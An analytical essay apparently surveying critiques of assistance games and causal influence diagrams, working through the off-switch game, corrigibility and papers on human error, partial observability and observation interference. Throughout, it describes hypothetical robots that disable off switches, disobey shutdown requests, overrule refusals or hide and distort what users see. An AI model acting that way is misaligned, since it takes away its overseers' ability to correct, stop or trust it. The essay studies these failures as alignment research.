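# Did assistance games and causal incentive diagrams leave out the hardest alignment problems?

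## The charge and the two formalisms it is aimed at

Assistance games and causal influence diagrams are mathematical frameworks for studying whether a machine will do what people want. In an assistance game, a human and a machine share a goal, but only the human knows it at the start, so the machine has to infer it from what the human does. A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects that marks an agent's decision and its payoff. Researchers use it to work out what the agent would benefit from observing or controlling. Papers on both frameworks have appeared at mainstream AI conferences.

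In response to that standing, part of the AI safety community has complained that the mathematics is clean because it leaves out whatever makes alignment hard, where alignment means getting a machine to pursue the goals of the people it serves. In a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a forum post that loosens the assumptions of a well-known assistance-game proof, a reader wrote that the original model "assumes away most of what makes the shutdown problem difficult". *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts a related dispute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, was trying to persuade CHAI, Stuart Russell's alignment centre at Berkeley, to abandon its preferred agenda.

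The complaint claims that the formalisms omit the hard cases, that this omission made them publishable, and that nobody ever repaired it. The first claim could be true and the other two false. One can test the first by reading the definitions and proofs, dropping an assumption and seeing what fails. Proving the omission would not establish the second, since every model leaves things out and reviewers may like a simple model for its simplicity. Testing that claim requires looking at what happened to papers that kept the hard cases in. A single successful follow-up would refute the third, so the more useful question is whether the follow-ups address the version of the problem that the critics had in mind.

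### Assistance games

A reward function assigns a number to what happens, higher for better. It is one part of a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning in AI. The other parts are a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. A planning algorithm then looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward. The reward function is the weak point because a person has to write it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely.

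In inverse reinforcement learning, the reverse of planning, a machine watches behaviour and infers the reward function that the behaviour seems to serve. In the Bayesian form, the machine starts with a prior, the probability it gives each possible reward function before seeing any evidence. It then multiplies each probability by how likely the observed behaviour would be under that reward function, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a kitchen robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want coffee or tea. It expects a coffee drinker to take down the coffee tin nine mornings in ten, and a tea drinker one morning in ten. These expectations are its human model, the assumed rule linking what a person values to what the person does. If the owner takes down the coffee tin one morning, the probability of coffee rises to 0.9. After a second such morning, it is about 0.988.

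Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in using this as it stands. A robot that simply takes over the reward function it has inferred will want coffee for itself. That is easy to fix, by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead. The deeper fault is that inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as someone going about a task alone, whereas people who know that a robot is learning from them will slow down, explain, and show it where the spare beans are. So they modelled both parties as players. The result, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), has these parts:

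| Part | What it is | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | where the tins, cups and kettle are |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | the actions open to the human and to the robot | take down a tin, boil water, wait |
| T | the transition rule: the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | a filled kettle usually boils |
| Θ | the set of possible reward parameters; the true one, θ, is visible only to the human | θ is "coffee" or "tea" |
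| R | the shared reward: a number for each state, pair of actions and θ | high when the wanted drink is on the table |
| P₀ | the prior over starting states and θ, which both players know | even odds |
| γ | the discount, between 0 and 1, on later rewards | a drink now beats a drink at noon |

The game starts with a draw of the initial state and θ from P₀. At each step, both players observe the state, act, and observe each other's action, and then the state changes according to T. Because the players share one reward function, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, even though the rules require neither.

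An example in the same paper shows how a human can get more reward by teaching the robot. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human's reward is θ for every paperclip and 1 − θ for every staple. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts with a flat prior over θ. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes only that θ is above one half, guesses 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. A human who instead makes one of each gives up 0.04, but a robot that reads this as near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50.

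But the robot has to read the signal correctly, and this depends on the first substantial assumption, that the two players can coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute the best pair of policies under this assumption, and acknowledge that a real CIRL agent would have to cope with coordination problems and uncertainty about the other player's strategy. They also prove that the game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with partly hidden states, in which the best behaviour depends only on the current state and the robot's probabilities over θ. This makes the game far easier to solve than cooperative games with private information in general. It also means that everything the robot can learn about human values has to fit into one distribution over one list of candidates fixed in advance.

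In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, CIRL's lead author, called it the "simplest base case" of an assistance game and said that the game people are actually in has many humans, rewards that change over time, and a great deal that nobody observes. He also said that assistance games are primarily a tool for analysis, and that building today's systems as solutions to one would not meaningfully reduce existential risk. He therefore agrees with the critics that CIRL leaves these complications out. The remaining dispute is whether conclusions drawn from the base case hold in the harder games.

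### Causal influence diagrams

The second formalism, the causal influence diagram, has no teacher or learner. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a directed graph without cycles, with three kinds of node. Chance nodes (called structure nodes in the paper) stand for facts about the world, decision nodes for the agent's choices, and utility nodes for what the agent is trying to maximise. An arrow means that one thing causally affects another, except that an arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can see when it chooses. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. Decision analysts had long used such diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt and colleagues used them instead to predict what a machine trained to maximise a given objective has reason to do.

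One of their examples is a system that recommends posts. With four nodes it looks like this:

- the user's opinion today (chance), with arrows to the posts, because the system can see it, and to the user's opinion tomorrow;
- the posts shown (decision), with arrows to the opinion tomorrow and to the clicks;
- the user's opinion tomorrow (chance), with an arrow to the clicks;
- the clicks (utility).

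The designers are happy for the system to fit posts to the user's existing opinion, but they do not want it to push the user towards opinions that make clicks more predictable. But the diagram has a path from the posts through tomorrow's opinion to the clicks. Such a path is the graphical sign of a possible instrumental control incentive, which is an agent's reason to influence a variable because doing so raises its utility. Removing the arrow from tomorrow's opinion to the clicks, for instance by scoring the system on clicks predicted from today's opinion, removes this sign. The analyst can check for it from the arrows alone, without numbers, but the arrows must be correct and the analyst must know beforehand which node is the decision.

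### Corrigibility and realizability

Much of the argument turns on whether a machine will let people correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, explain why this is not the default. An agent that maximises some utility function will usually score better by that function if it goes on maximising it, so it has a reason to resist being switched off or given a different one, even when it understands that its programmers made a mistake. They call a system corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

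1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least to report the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

The same paper separately lists five requirements for a utility function in a small model with a shutdown button, and later authors often mean this list when they refer to the "Soares criteria". *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for example, proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five across a certain class of problems.

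Importantly for the charge, Soares and colleagues had considered and rejected uncertainty about utility as a remedy in January 2015, well over a year before the CIRL paper. Their example is an agent instructed to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans. Its programmers assume they can stop it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent is uncertain about many things and would use evidence to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. The programmers' mistake is in the rule the agent uses to learn what is good, and evidence interpreted by that rule does not correct it.

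CIRL took the approach that Soares and colleagues had advised against. A companion paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), proved that a robot trying to serve a rational human's wishes never does worse by leaving that human in control of its off switch. The approach was established in the field by 2018, when *AGI Safety Literature Review* listed CIRL-style uncertainty as one of three ways to counter a machine's drive to preserve itself. The other two are to make the machine indifferent to shutdown and to have it act as if shutdown will never happen.

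Whether the robot's uncertainty works as intended depends on realizability, the assumption that the prior gives the true hypothesis a positive probability. Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of zero. In the kitchen example, suppose the owner wants cocoa, which is not in Θ, and takes down the coffee tin every morning to reach the cocoa behind it. After three mornings the robot puts the probability of coffee above 0.998, and more mornings only make it surer. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that the deference results stop applying here, because they require the robot's probabilities over θ to be correct, and with an error in the prior or the reward function those probabilities never approach the truth. Carey considers it intractable to reason over all possible worlds and value functions, so designers will have to use approximations, each of which could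 contain mistakes. Hadfield-Menell conceded a similar point on AXRP, saying that current methods of inference cannot track the kinds of uncertainty one would want a truly advanced system to track.

### What might count as a hard problem

Critics who say the formalisms assume away the hard part of alignment do not all agree on which part that is. In a 2022 post, Nate Soares, first author of the corrigibility paper, used "hard bit" to mean the moment when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its good behaviour does not. He reviewed research plans ranging from truthful AI to interpretability and objected that several would work only if that moment never came. He accepted that a reader might not believe in the problem, but said that such a reader was offering an objection, not a solution. In an earlier post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he had judged it harder to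 aim a powerful system at anything at all than to choose the target. Neither formalism addresses that difficulty. A CIRL robot maximises human reward by definition, and the definition does not explain how to train a machine to do so.

Six other candidate problems arise even when a machine pursues the objective it was built to pursue, and each concerns a specific part of the definitions above.

A model of values is wrong, as in the cocoa case, when the true θ is missing from Θ or the function R contains a mistake.

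A robot that defers to humans only because it is unsure what they want has less reason to defer as it learns their preferences. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference, and researchers have long disputed how much it damages the case for assistance games.

Another problem is human error of an unknown kind. Mistakes themselves are manageable. The commenter under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* thought that things go mostly well with an irrational human if the robot knows exactly how she is irrational. Some work in this direction counts against "never repaired". Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve CIRL games that also drops the requirement of a rational human. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) studies robots that misjudge whether they are being taught,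 and proves that a robot which takes a teacher's actions at face value does better than one which reads lessons into the actions of someone who is not teaching. Relaxing the rationality requirement is a real gain, but it does not enable a robot to cope with errors that nobody has described to it.

Both formalisms also assume the agent is already defined, either as a player with its own action set or as a node marked "decision". A real program runs on hardware that is part of the world, where people and other programs can alter it, and no part of that world is labeled as the agent.

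The recommender's designers feared that it would influence users' preferences. A causal influence diagram can at least represent this influence, if it includes the right arrows. In CIRL the influence cannot occur, because the reward parameters are static by definition. For example, offering coffee to a tea drinker can never make them prefer coffee.

Finally, a CIRL game has only one human. A household with a coffee drinker, a tea drinker and one kettle has two principals (people on whose behalf the machine acts) and no single θ that both would accept as their own. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned the case of several humans as an interesting extension, in which the robot would try to maximise the collective utility of people with competing objectives. They compared it to mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for groups whose members may gain by misreporting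 what they want.

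## The off-switch game and its assumptions

The argument that uncertainty makes a machine accept correction rests on a game small enough to solve by hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot that is considering a single action and a human who has an off switch. The action is worth some amount U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Since this is an assistance game, the robot wants U to be high for her sake. It moves first and has three options:

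- Act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. This yields U.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Announce the action and wait. The human then either lets the robot go ahead, which yields U, or presses the switch, which yields 0.

The off-switch game mostly tests whether the robot tolerates shutdown, which is one of the four conditions that Soares and colleagues set for corrigibility. The robot has no way to deceive anyone, and it doesn't build other systems.

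### Why the robot waits for a rational human

A rational human lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is zero or more. Waiting therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Averaging over the robot's beliefs preserves this order:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can do without her. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to the classical decision-theory theorem that free information never has negative expected value. Here the information is the sign of U.

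Stuart Russell illustrates the theorem with a hotel booking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells it with a person called Alice and an assistant called Rob. Rob can book Alice an expensive hotel but is unsure of its value to her, U, which it believes is uniformly distributed between −40 and 60. Booking is worth the average, 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel, which is then worth 30 to her on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses and nothing happens, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more than booking because it lets Alice prevent the bad bookings, which would come up 40% of the time and be worth −20 on average.

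This benefit depends entirely on the link between her answer and U. If the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike, waiting would yield U with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, which never beats the better of acting and shutting down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this comparison to distinguish their result from that of Soares and colleagues, whose best machine was merely indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off.

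The benefit of asking also shrinks as the robot grows more confident. Neth changes the range of U to [−10, 90], so Rob is 90% sure Alice wants the hotel. Booking now has an expected value of 40, and asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still asks, but gains only 0.5 by doing so. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by asking, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it will wait for the human only if the human is perfectly rational. When the machine has finished learning, this is called the problem of fully updated deference.

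### When the human makes mistakes

Now let Alice give the wrong answer with probability p, regardless of what the hotel is worth. Right answers are worth 18 on average, as before. If she always answered wrongly, she would refuse every good hotel and accept every bad one, which is worth 0.4 × −20 = −8. Asking is therefore worth

18(1 − p) − 8p = 18 − 26p

Booking outright is still worth 10, so Rob stops asking once p exceeds 8/26, or about 0.31. This threshold allows a good deal of error, but only because Rob is so unsure. The more confident Rob compares 40.5 − 41p with 40, and books without asking once p exceeds about 1.2%, the figure Neth reports. In general, a robot that would otherwise act asks as long as p is below L/(G + L), where G is the expected gain from the cases where the action is good and L is the expected loss from the cases where it is bad. A robot that is almost sure it is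 doing good has a tiny L, so it tolerates almost no human error.

When the human can err, then, the theorem no longer guarantees that the robot will let itself be switched off, though the robot still tends to. "The Off-Switch Game" states this limit alongside the theorem and gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else on board. It argues that a responsible car would not offer the child an off switch.

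"The Off-Switch Game" models human error in a less harmful form than a fixed error probability p. The human lets the action proceed with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how irrational she is, so most of her mistakes happen when little is at stake. With β = 20 in the original hotel example, Alice rejects a hotel worth 60 about 5% of the time and accepts one worth −5 about 44% of the time. She errs in 24% of cases overall, and asking her is still worth 13.7. If she were equally likely to err on every hotel, with the same overall error rate, asking her would be worth 11.7.

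For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of waiting over the next best option:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, π′(U) is the slope of that function, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The slope measures how strongly her decision responds to the action's value. The last term is the value that would be lost through her interventions if they were unrelated to U. The robot's uncertainty and the human's responsiveness both favour waiting, while the robot's confidence counts against waiting.

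Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy report of the human's preference, it produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that strengthens its incentive to wait but lowers the value it produces, and the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

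Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that normal beliefs and this particular kind of error are seldom natural assumptions. They replace the irrational human with a rational one whose utility function has, with some probability, the opposite sign. The robot does not know which version it faces. They then reduce its decision to five numbers: the probability that U is positive, the average of U when it is positive, the average when it is negative, and the probability of a right answer in each of those two cases. In the notation used above, with r⁺ for the probability that she accepts a good action and r⁻ for the probability that she refuses a bad one, asking beats acting when

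L × r⁻ > G × (1 − r⁺)

In words, the losses she rightly prevents must exceed the gains she wrongly turns down.

Separating wrong approvals from wrong refusals, instead of combining them in a single p, shows that only wrong refusals can make asking worse than acting. A robot's willingness to ask is therefore a poor measure of how safe the human is. Suppose Alice agrees to everything. Asking her is then worth 10, the same as booking outright, so Rob loses nothing by asking her forever, but her off switch never protects her. If she instead refuses every bad hotel but also some good ones, Rob keeps asking until she turns down about 44% of the good ones.

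Wängberg and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they present it as a complete account of the robot's behaviour for any belief and any kind of irrationality. Their formula multiplies an average chance of a right answer by an average stake, which is correct only if Alice's mistakes are as common when the stakes are high as when they are low. For the Alice who errs mainly when the stakes are low, the formula gives the value of asking as 11.9, when the true figure is 13.7. The trade-off between prevented losses and refused gains does hold for any kind of error. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still makes the deference result conditional on the agent having calibrated uncertainty and regarding human interventions as sufficiently rational signals.

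### Longer games and the cost of asking

In the original game, a robot gives up nothing by shutting down, because the game has no later rounds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left longer games to future work. They also warned that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch and learn what it needs to know before deciding what to do.

Freedman and Gleave consider repeated play in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. In their version, the human can ask for a shutdown but cannot force one, and a corrigible robot complies. They imagine a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions. The robot proposes one, the human tells it to shut off, and it correctly concludes that the proposed action is bad. If the game ended there, the robot would have no reason to stay on. With 99 rounds left, it does better to ignore the instruction, do nothing that round, and propose the other action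 in the next. The robot therefore disobeys a rational human even though it shares her goal and has understood her correctly.

The problem arises because "off" has to mean both "not that" and "stop altogether". Freedman and Gleave add a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. A rational human who rejects a proposal but still has some use for the robot will now say "wait", so if she says "off", the robot has no incentive to stay on. This restores deference, but it still relies on the human choosing the correct reply.

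That is harder to expect in a long game, where the human may have to judge plans with many steps. Freedman and Gleave argue that her errors will probably grow with the length of the plans, making the robot more willing to disregard her. They suggest that she approve only plans in which the robot checks with her before each small step. A commenter doubted that small steps are safe to judge. For example, a person asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection could assess each bit without knowing what the whole message would do.

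Frequent checking also takes up Alice's time. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. If a question lowers Alice's payoff by c points, asking about the hotel is worth 18 − c, and Rob stops asking when c exceeds 8. The confident Rob stops asking when c exceeds half a point. It would still obey if she told it to stop, but she may not hear of the booking in time to do so.

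Freedman and Gleave's conclusion is more hopeful than their title. They write that the deference result is highly sensitive to its assumptions and that researchers should not expect such proofs to carry over to real systems. But they also observe that their disobedient robots mostly pause, gather information or fall back on caution, and are unlikely to carry out the action that the human rejected. They therefore suggest that corrigibility "may fail gracefully" and call for research on approximate versions of it.

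The hopeful part applies better to repeated play than to human error. Suppose Alice answers wrongly 35% of the time, and Rob asks about the first hotel anyway. If she refuses, Rob's expected value for the booking is still positive, at about 2.3, so his best move is to book the hotel she has just turned down. The threshold is the same as before, so whenever a robot prefers not to ask, it would also prefer to overrule a refusal.

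In the discussion under the post, Gleave defended the original work on different grounds. As far as Gleave knew, the researchers who developed CIRL had never believed that it solved corrigibility under the kinds of error Carey introduced. Gleave also did not want an assistant that meets the strict definition of corrigibility, because one that asks only when unsure seemed better, provided its uncertainty is calibrated. The same commenter who worried about internet bits replied that CIRL offers only "object-level corrigibility", meaning that users can correct what the robot believes about its objective but not the procedure by which it forms those beliefs.

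*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game's model of deference to many steps. At each step, an AI chooses either to act on its own ("play") or to ask for oversight. With only one step, the model reduces to the off-switch game, except that the AI's incentive to permit oversight comes from rewards it has learned rather than from uncertainty about what the human values.

### Whether the robot values an answer

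The likeness between asking and learning carries much of the argument, and Neth attacks it on two fronts.

I. J. Good's 1967 theorem about free information applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that advanced machines will meet either condition. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and Neth thinks designers might reasonably build machines that follow one, because many people are averse to risk in this way. Such a machine sometimes declines free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. Machines that use ranges of probability instead of exact numbers can do the same.

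A real machine would have to approximate Bayesian updating, because exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard. A sensible machine would also allow for the chance that its updating might go wrong. According to Neth, however small that chance is, there is some situation in which the machine's best choice is to refuse free information.

This shows that counterexamples exist, but not that decisions about off switches are often among them. Neth also notes that the point depends on how one interprets the game. If Alice cuts the power by pressing the switch, her decision takes effect whether or not Rob learns the right thing from it. The argument about learning applies when Rob hears her decision and then chooses how to respond, as in Freedman and Gleave's version.

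Neth's other argument, the source of the 1.2% threshold, concerns misleading answers. Alice might mumble, lie, answer strategically or deceive herself about what she wants. If the chance of this is 2%, asking her and deferring to her answer is worth about 39.7 to the confident Rob, while booking outright is worth 40. Rob still meets every condition of Good's theorem and loses nothing by hearing her answer. It would book the hotel whatever she said, so listening is also worth 40. A machine can value information and still be unwilling to give up the option of overruling her, as deferring requires.

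Designers could try to build Rob so that it never suspects people of misleading it. Neth expects this would make Rob bad at any task that needs an accurate picture of human psychology, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, so people probably wouldn't use it for anything important.

A referee objected to Neth that if Alice's answers are unreliable, a robot working for her shouldn't always follow them. Smitha Milli, with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, had made a similar argument in 2017. According to *The Veto Variable*, they found that an agent can do better by inferring what an imperfectly rational person prefers, and acting on that, than by following literal instructions. Neth grants that Rob is acting rationally given its beliefs. The outcome now depends on whether those beliefs were sensible to begin with. In the original game, Rob asks under any prior that allows U to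 be either positive or negative, but once answers can mislead, it asks under some priors and goes ahead under others. Writing a good prior over human preferences is presumably as hard as writing a good reward function, which is the task the approach was meant to spare designers.

Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, with higher stakes than a hotel bill, in which a plan to halt climate change would turn the sky permanently orange. A machine that is confident enough in the plan would carry it out without asking.

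The guarantee fails on Neth's account, though Rob may still defer most of the time. Neth does not think that is enough for what Russell calls provably beneficial AI, since a single failure could be irreversible and misleading signals are common. The paper concludes that strong assumptions yield interesting theorems about machines that may never exist, while weak assumptions cover more of the machines that might exist but allow us to prove little about them. Neth allows that some intermediate assumptions might work, and considers the argument compatible with teaching machines what people want as they go along. The 2017 paper already included human error, but Neth adds that error makes the result depend on the prior, which supports the critics more than the mere fact that people make mistakes.

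### When the robot knows things the human does not

In all these versions the human can be careless or devious, but she has access to the facts that matter. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues including Russell, drops this assumption, so each player sees only part of the situation. It keeps the favourable assumptions: the players share a payoff, the game lasts a single round, asking the human carries no penalty, and the human is perfectly rational.

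In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to be of a legacy type, made for version 1.0, or a modern type, made for 2.0, and only the assistant sees which. Running the code has these payoffs, while leaving it alone is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
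|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. The user does not know the type of code, so on version 1.0 she weighs +3 against −5 and refuses. On version 2.0 she weighs −1 against +5 and agrees. The average over the four cells is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and checks with her only about modern code. The legacy column contributes 3 and −1. In the modern column she refuses on version 1.0, which avoids the crash, and agrees on version 2.0, which earns 5. The average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues prove that no pair of strategies does better, so the best assistant sometimes acts without asking the user, even when she is perfectly rational.

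They also establish when deference is optimal again. If the human knows everything relevant that the assistant sees, an optimal assistant can always defer, even if the human is ignorant of much else. The same holds if the assistant can tell her everything it has seen. In the file example, a message giving the type of code would let the user decide correctly in every cell, for an average of 2. Conversely, if the human can tell the assistant everything she knows, the assistant never needs to defer.

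Between these extremes, sensible remedies can backfire. Garber and colleagues vary the example so that the system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability, and the code is of type A or B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the best assistant asks about both types. She agrees on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the full version number, the best assistant runs type A without asking and asks only about type B, which she refuses on 1.0 and accepts on 1.1 and 2.0. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant defers to her half as often even though she is better informed.

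Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can also defer less when it has less information, when it can send the human more messages, or when the human can send it fewer. They prove that such cases exist, not that they are typical. These cases arise because information and messages affect which combinations of circumstances the two players can single out together. New information may let them run the code in a better set of cases, but doing so may require the assistant to defer less.

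Asking can also work as a signal. In the file example, a user who knows the assistant's strategy can tell from being asked that the code is modern. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) finds the same effect in a model where both sides hold private information and asking and overseeing carry penalties. In its two-state version of the off-switch game, the AI's best strategy is to ask only in the state where the human might need to stop it. If it also asked in the harmless state, she could no longer tell from the question which state she was in. But Garber and colleagues' results about changing what each side observes do not depend on signalling, since they also hold for a human who ignores the assistant's behaviour when she decides.

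Each departure from deference in these games raises the human's payoff, so it is fair to ask why it is a problem. Garber and colleagues answer that understanding shutdown incentives is useful whether or not shutdown is desirable, and that the payoff function may omit something the human cares about, in which case an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise it may do harm. The second answer assumes that the reward function can be wrong, which their model excludes. They conclude that payoff and deference can conflict, and that designers should not expect more information or communication to reconcile them automatically. They leave open how often such cases arise in real life.

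This result is harder to reconcile with the charge against assistance games than the results about human error are. The original theorem fails even with a rational human, a correct prior and a shared goal. It does so when the machine knows a good deal that its overseer does not, which is the situation that makes shutdown worrying in the first place.

### Assistants that limit what the human sees

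A human with an off switch decides whether to use it based on what she observes, and an assistant can also influence what she observes. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that fully shares her goals would ever have reason to show her less. They say an action interferes with her observations if another action has the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but gives her a more informative signal. They find three reasons the best assistant might interfere.

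One reason for an assistant to interfere with what a user sees is that it knows something it can't communicate any other way. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for running computations on graphics chips, and will pick one from the list. Only the assistant can see which versions are compatible with her other software, so the best assistant hides the incompatible ones. This removes true information from her screen, but if she knows how the assistant filters the list, she learns more from the short version than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that although individual acts of interference can be necessary, there is always an optimal pair of strategies for the user and the assistant in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not make the user less informed. If the assistant can tell the user what it knows, it doesn't need to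 interfere even in individual cases.

The assistant may also mislead the user to find out what she likes. Suppose she has to choose between two machines on a computing cluster, both built around ordinary processors. She cares a great deal about whether a machine has graphics chips, and only slightly about the brand of processor. The assistant will later have to choose for her between a machine with graphics chips and one without, and it does not know which she prefers. If she picks her favourite from what she sees, the assistant's best response is to make one machine look as if it has graphics chips and watch which she picks. It learns her strong preference, but misinforms her about a small choice. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant does not need to do this if the two can communicate freely. It would also not need to if they had agreed beforehand that choosing machine 1 means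 "I prefer graphics chips", but Emmons and colleagues consider such a convention implausible.

The remaining reason is human error. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The assistant can show her the full manual, which says how much better one setting is, or a summary that says only which is better. With the summary, the better setting always has an expected value of 4 and the other 0. With the manual, she chooses between 1 and 0 half the time and between 7 and 0 the other half. If she errs mostly when the difference is small, she gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. In this example, the summary is better only if her rationality is above a certain level, because a very erratic user gains more from seeing the large difference than she loses from seeing the small one.

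Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopper choosing among five products, each with one quality that she sees and another that the assistant may see. An assistant with no private information did only harm when it hid products. The more the assistant knew that she did not, the more hiding products helped, until hiding them removed too much of her own information. When her choices were close to random, the best assistant hid every product but one and so chose for her.

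This is consistent with the off-switch theorem, because a robot could arrange what the human sees and then wait for her decision. But it makes that deference less valuable, since her decision is no longer an independent check. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, only less certain ones. Knowing the policy is a demanding condition, and the cluster user who takes her screen at face value does not meet it, so she ends up with a false belief about the machine.

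Their comparison with current training methods is more favourable to assistance games. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to get good ratings from people, and earlier work found that this can reward a model for hiding error messages. Emmons and colleagues describe a case in which an assistant installs software on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation succeeds half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which gives her a reward of 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, she does best by not running it, for a reward of 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success, for an expected reward of 0.5. An assistant that maximises her actual reward therefore turns logging on, which reveals its own failures.

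Every assistant in their proofs is optimal and shares the human's goals, so all the interference they describe benefits her by definition. They conclude that interference is not inherently bad, and expect real assistants to interfere for a mixture of good and bad reasons. An overseer who catches an assistant hiding part of a list therefore cannot infer from that alone that its goals differ from hers.

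## Carey's games with a wrong reward function

In the games so far, the human and the robot share one payoff function, so a robot that overrules her does so for her benefit. Carey considers what happens when programmers give the robot the wrong function. Carey's games adapt a model in which the human gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to carry it out. She knows the reward parameter θ, which the robot infers from her orders. Carey adds a shutdown action, available only in certain states, and a chance that the robot's reward function differs from hers.

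In every game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Independently of θ, the robot has the correct reward function with probability 0.9 and a version with a sign error with probability 0.1. It has the right prior over θ but does not know that its reward function might be wrong. It assumes that the human gives the best order more than 99% of the time and a random one otherwise. For each game, Carey asks whether any way of giving orders would leave the human with a positive expected reward.

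### A sign error and a shutdown button

The simplest game has no button. The robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human orders the gamble when θ is 0 and the safe option when θ is 1. A correct robot obeys, and she gets 1.5 on average.

The sign error changes the gamble's payoff to 2 + 52θ, so a faulty robot values it at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it gambles whatever she orders and whatever it believes about θ. This is harmless when θ is 0, but she loses 50 when θ is 1. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the remaining cases cannot make up the loss, and the highest expected value she can achieve is −1.05.

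That result depends on how much is at stake. If she could lose only 28 on the gamble, she would still come out slightly ahead, even counting the faulty robots. The games show that an error can make a robot worse than useless, but not how often real errors would do so.

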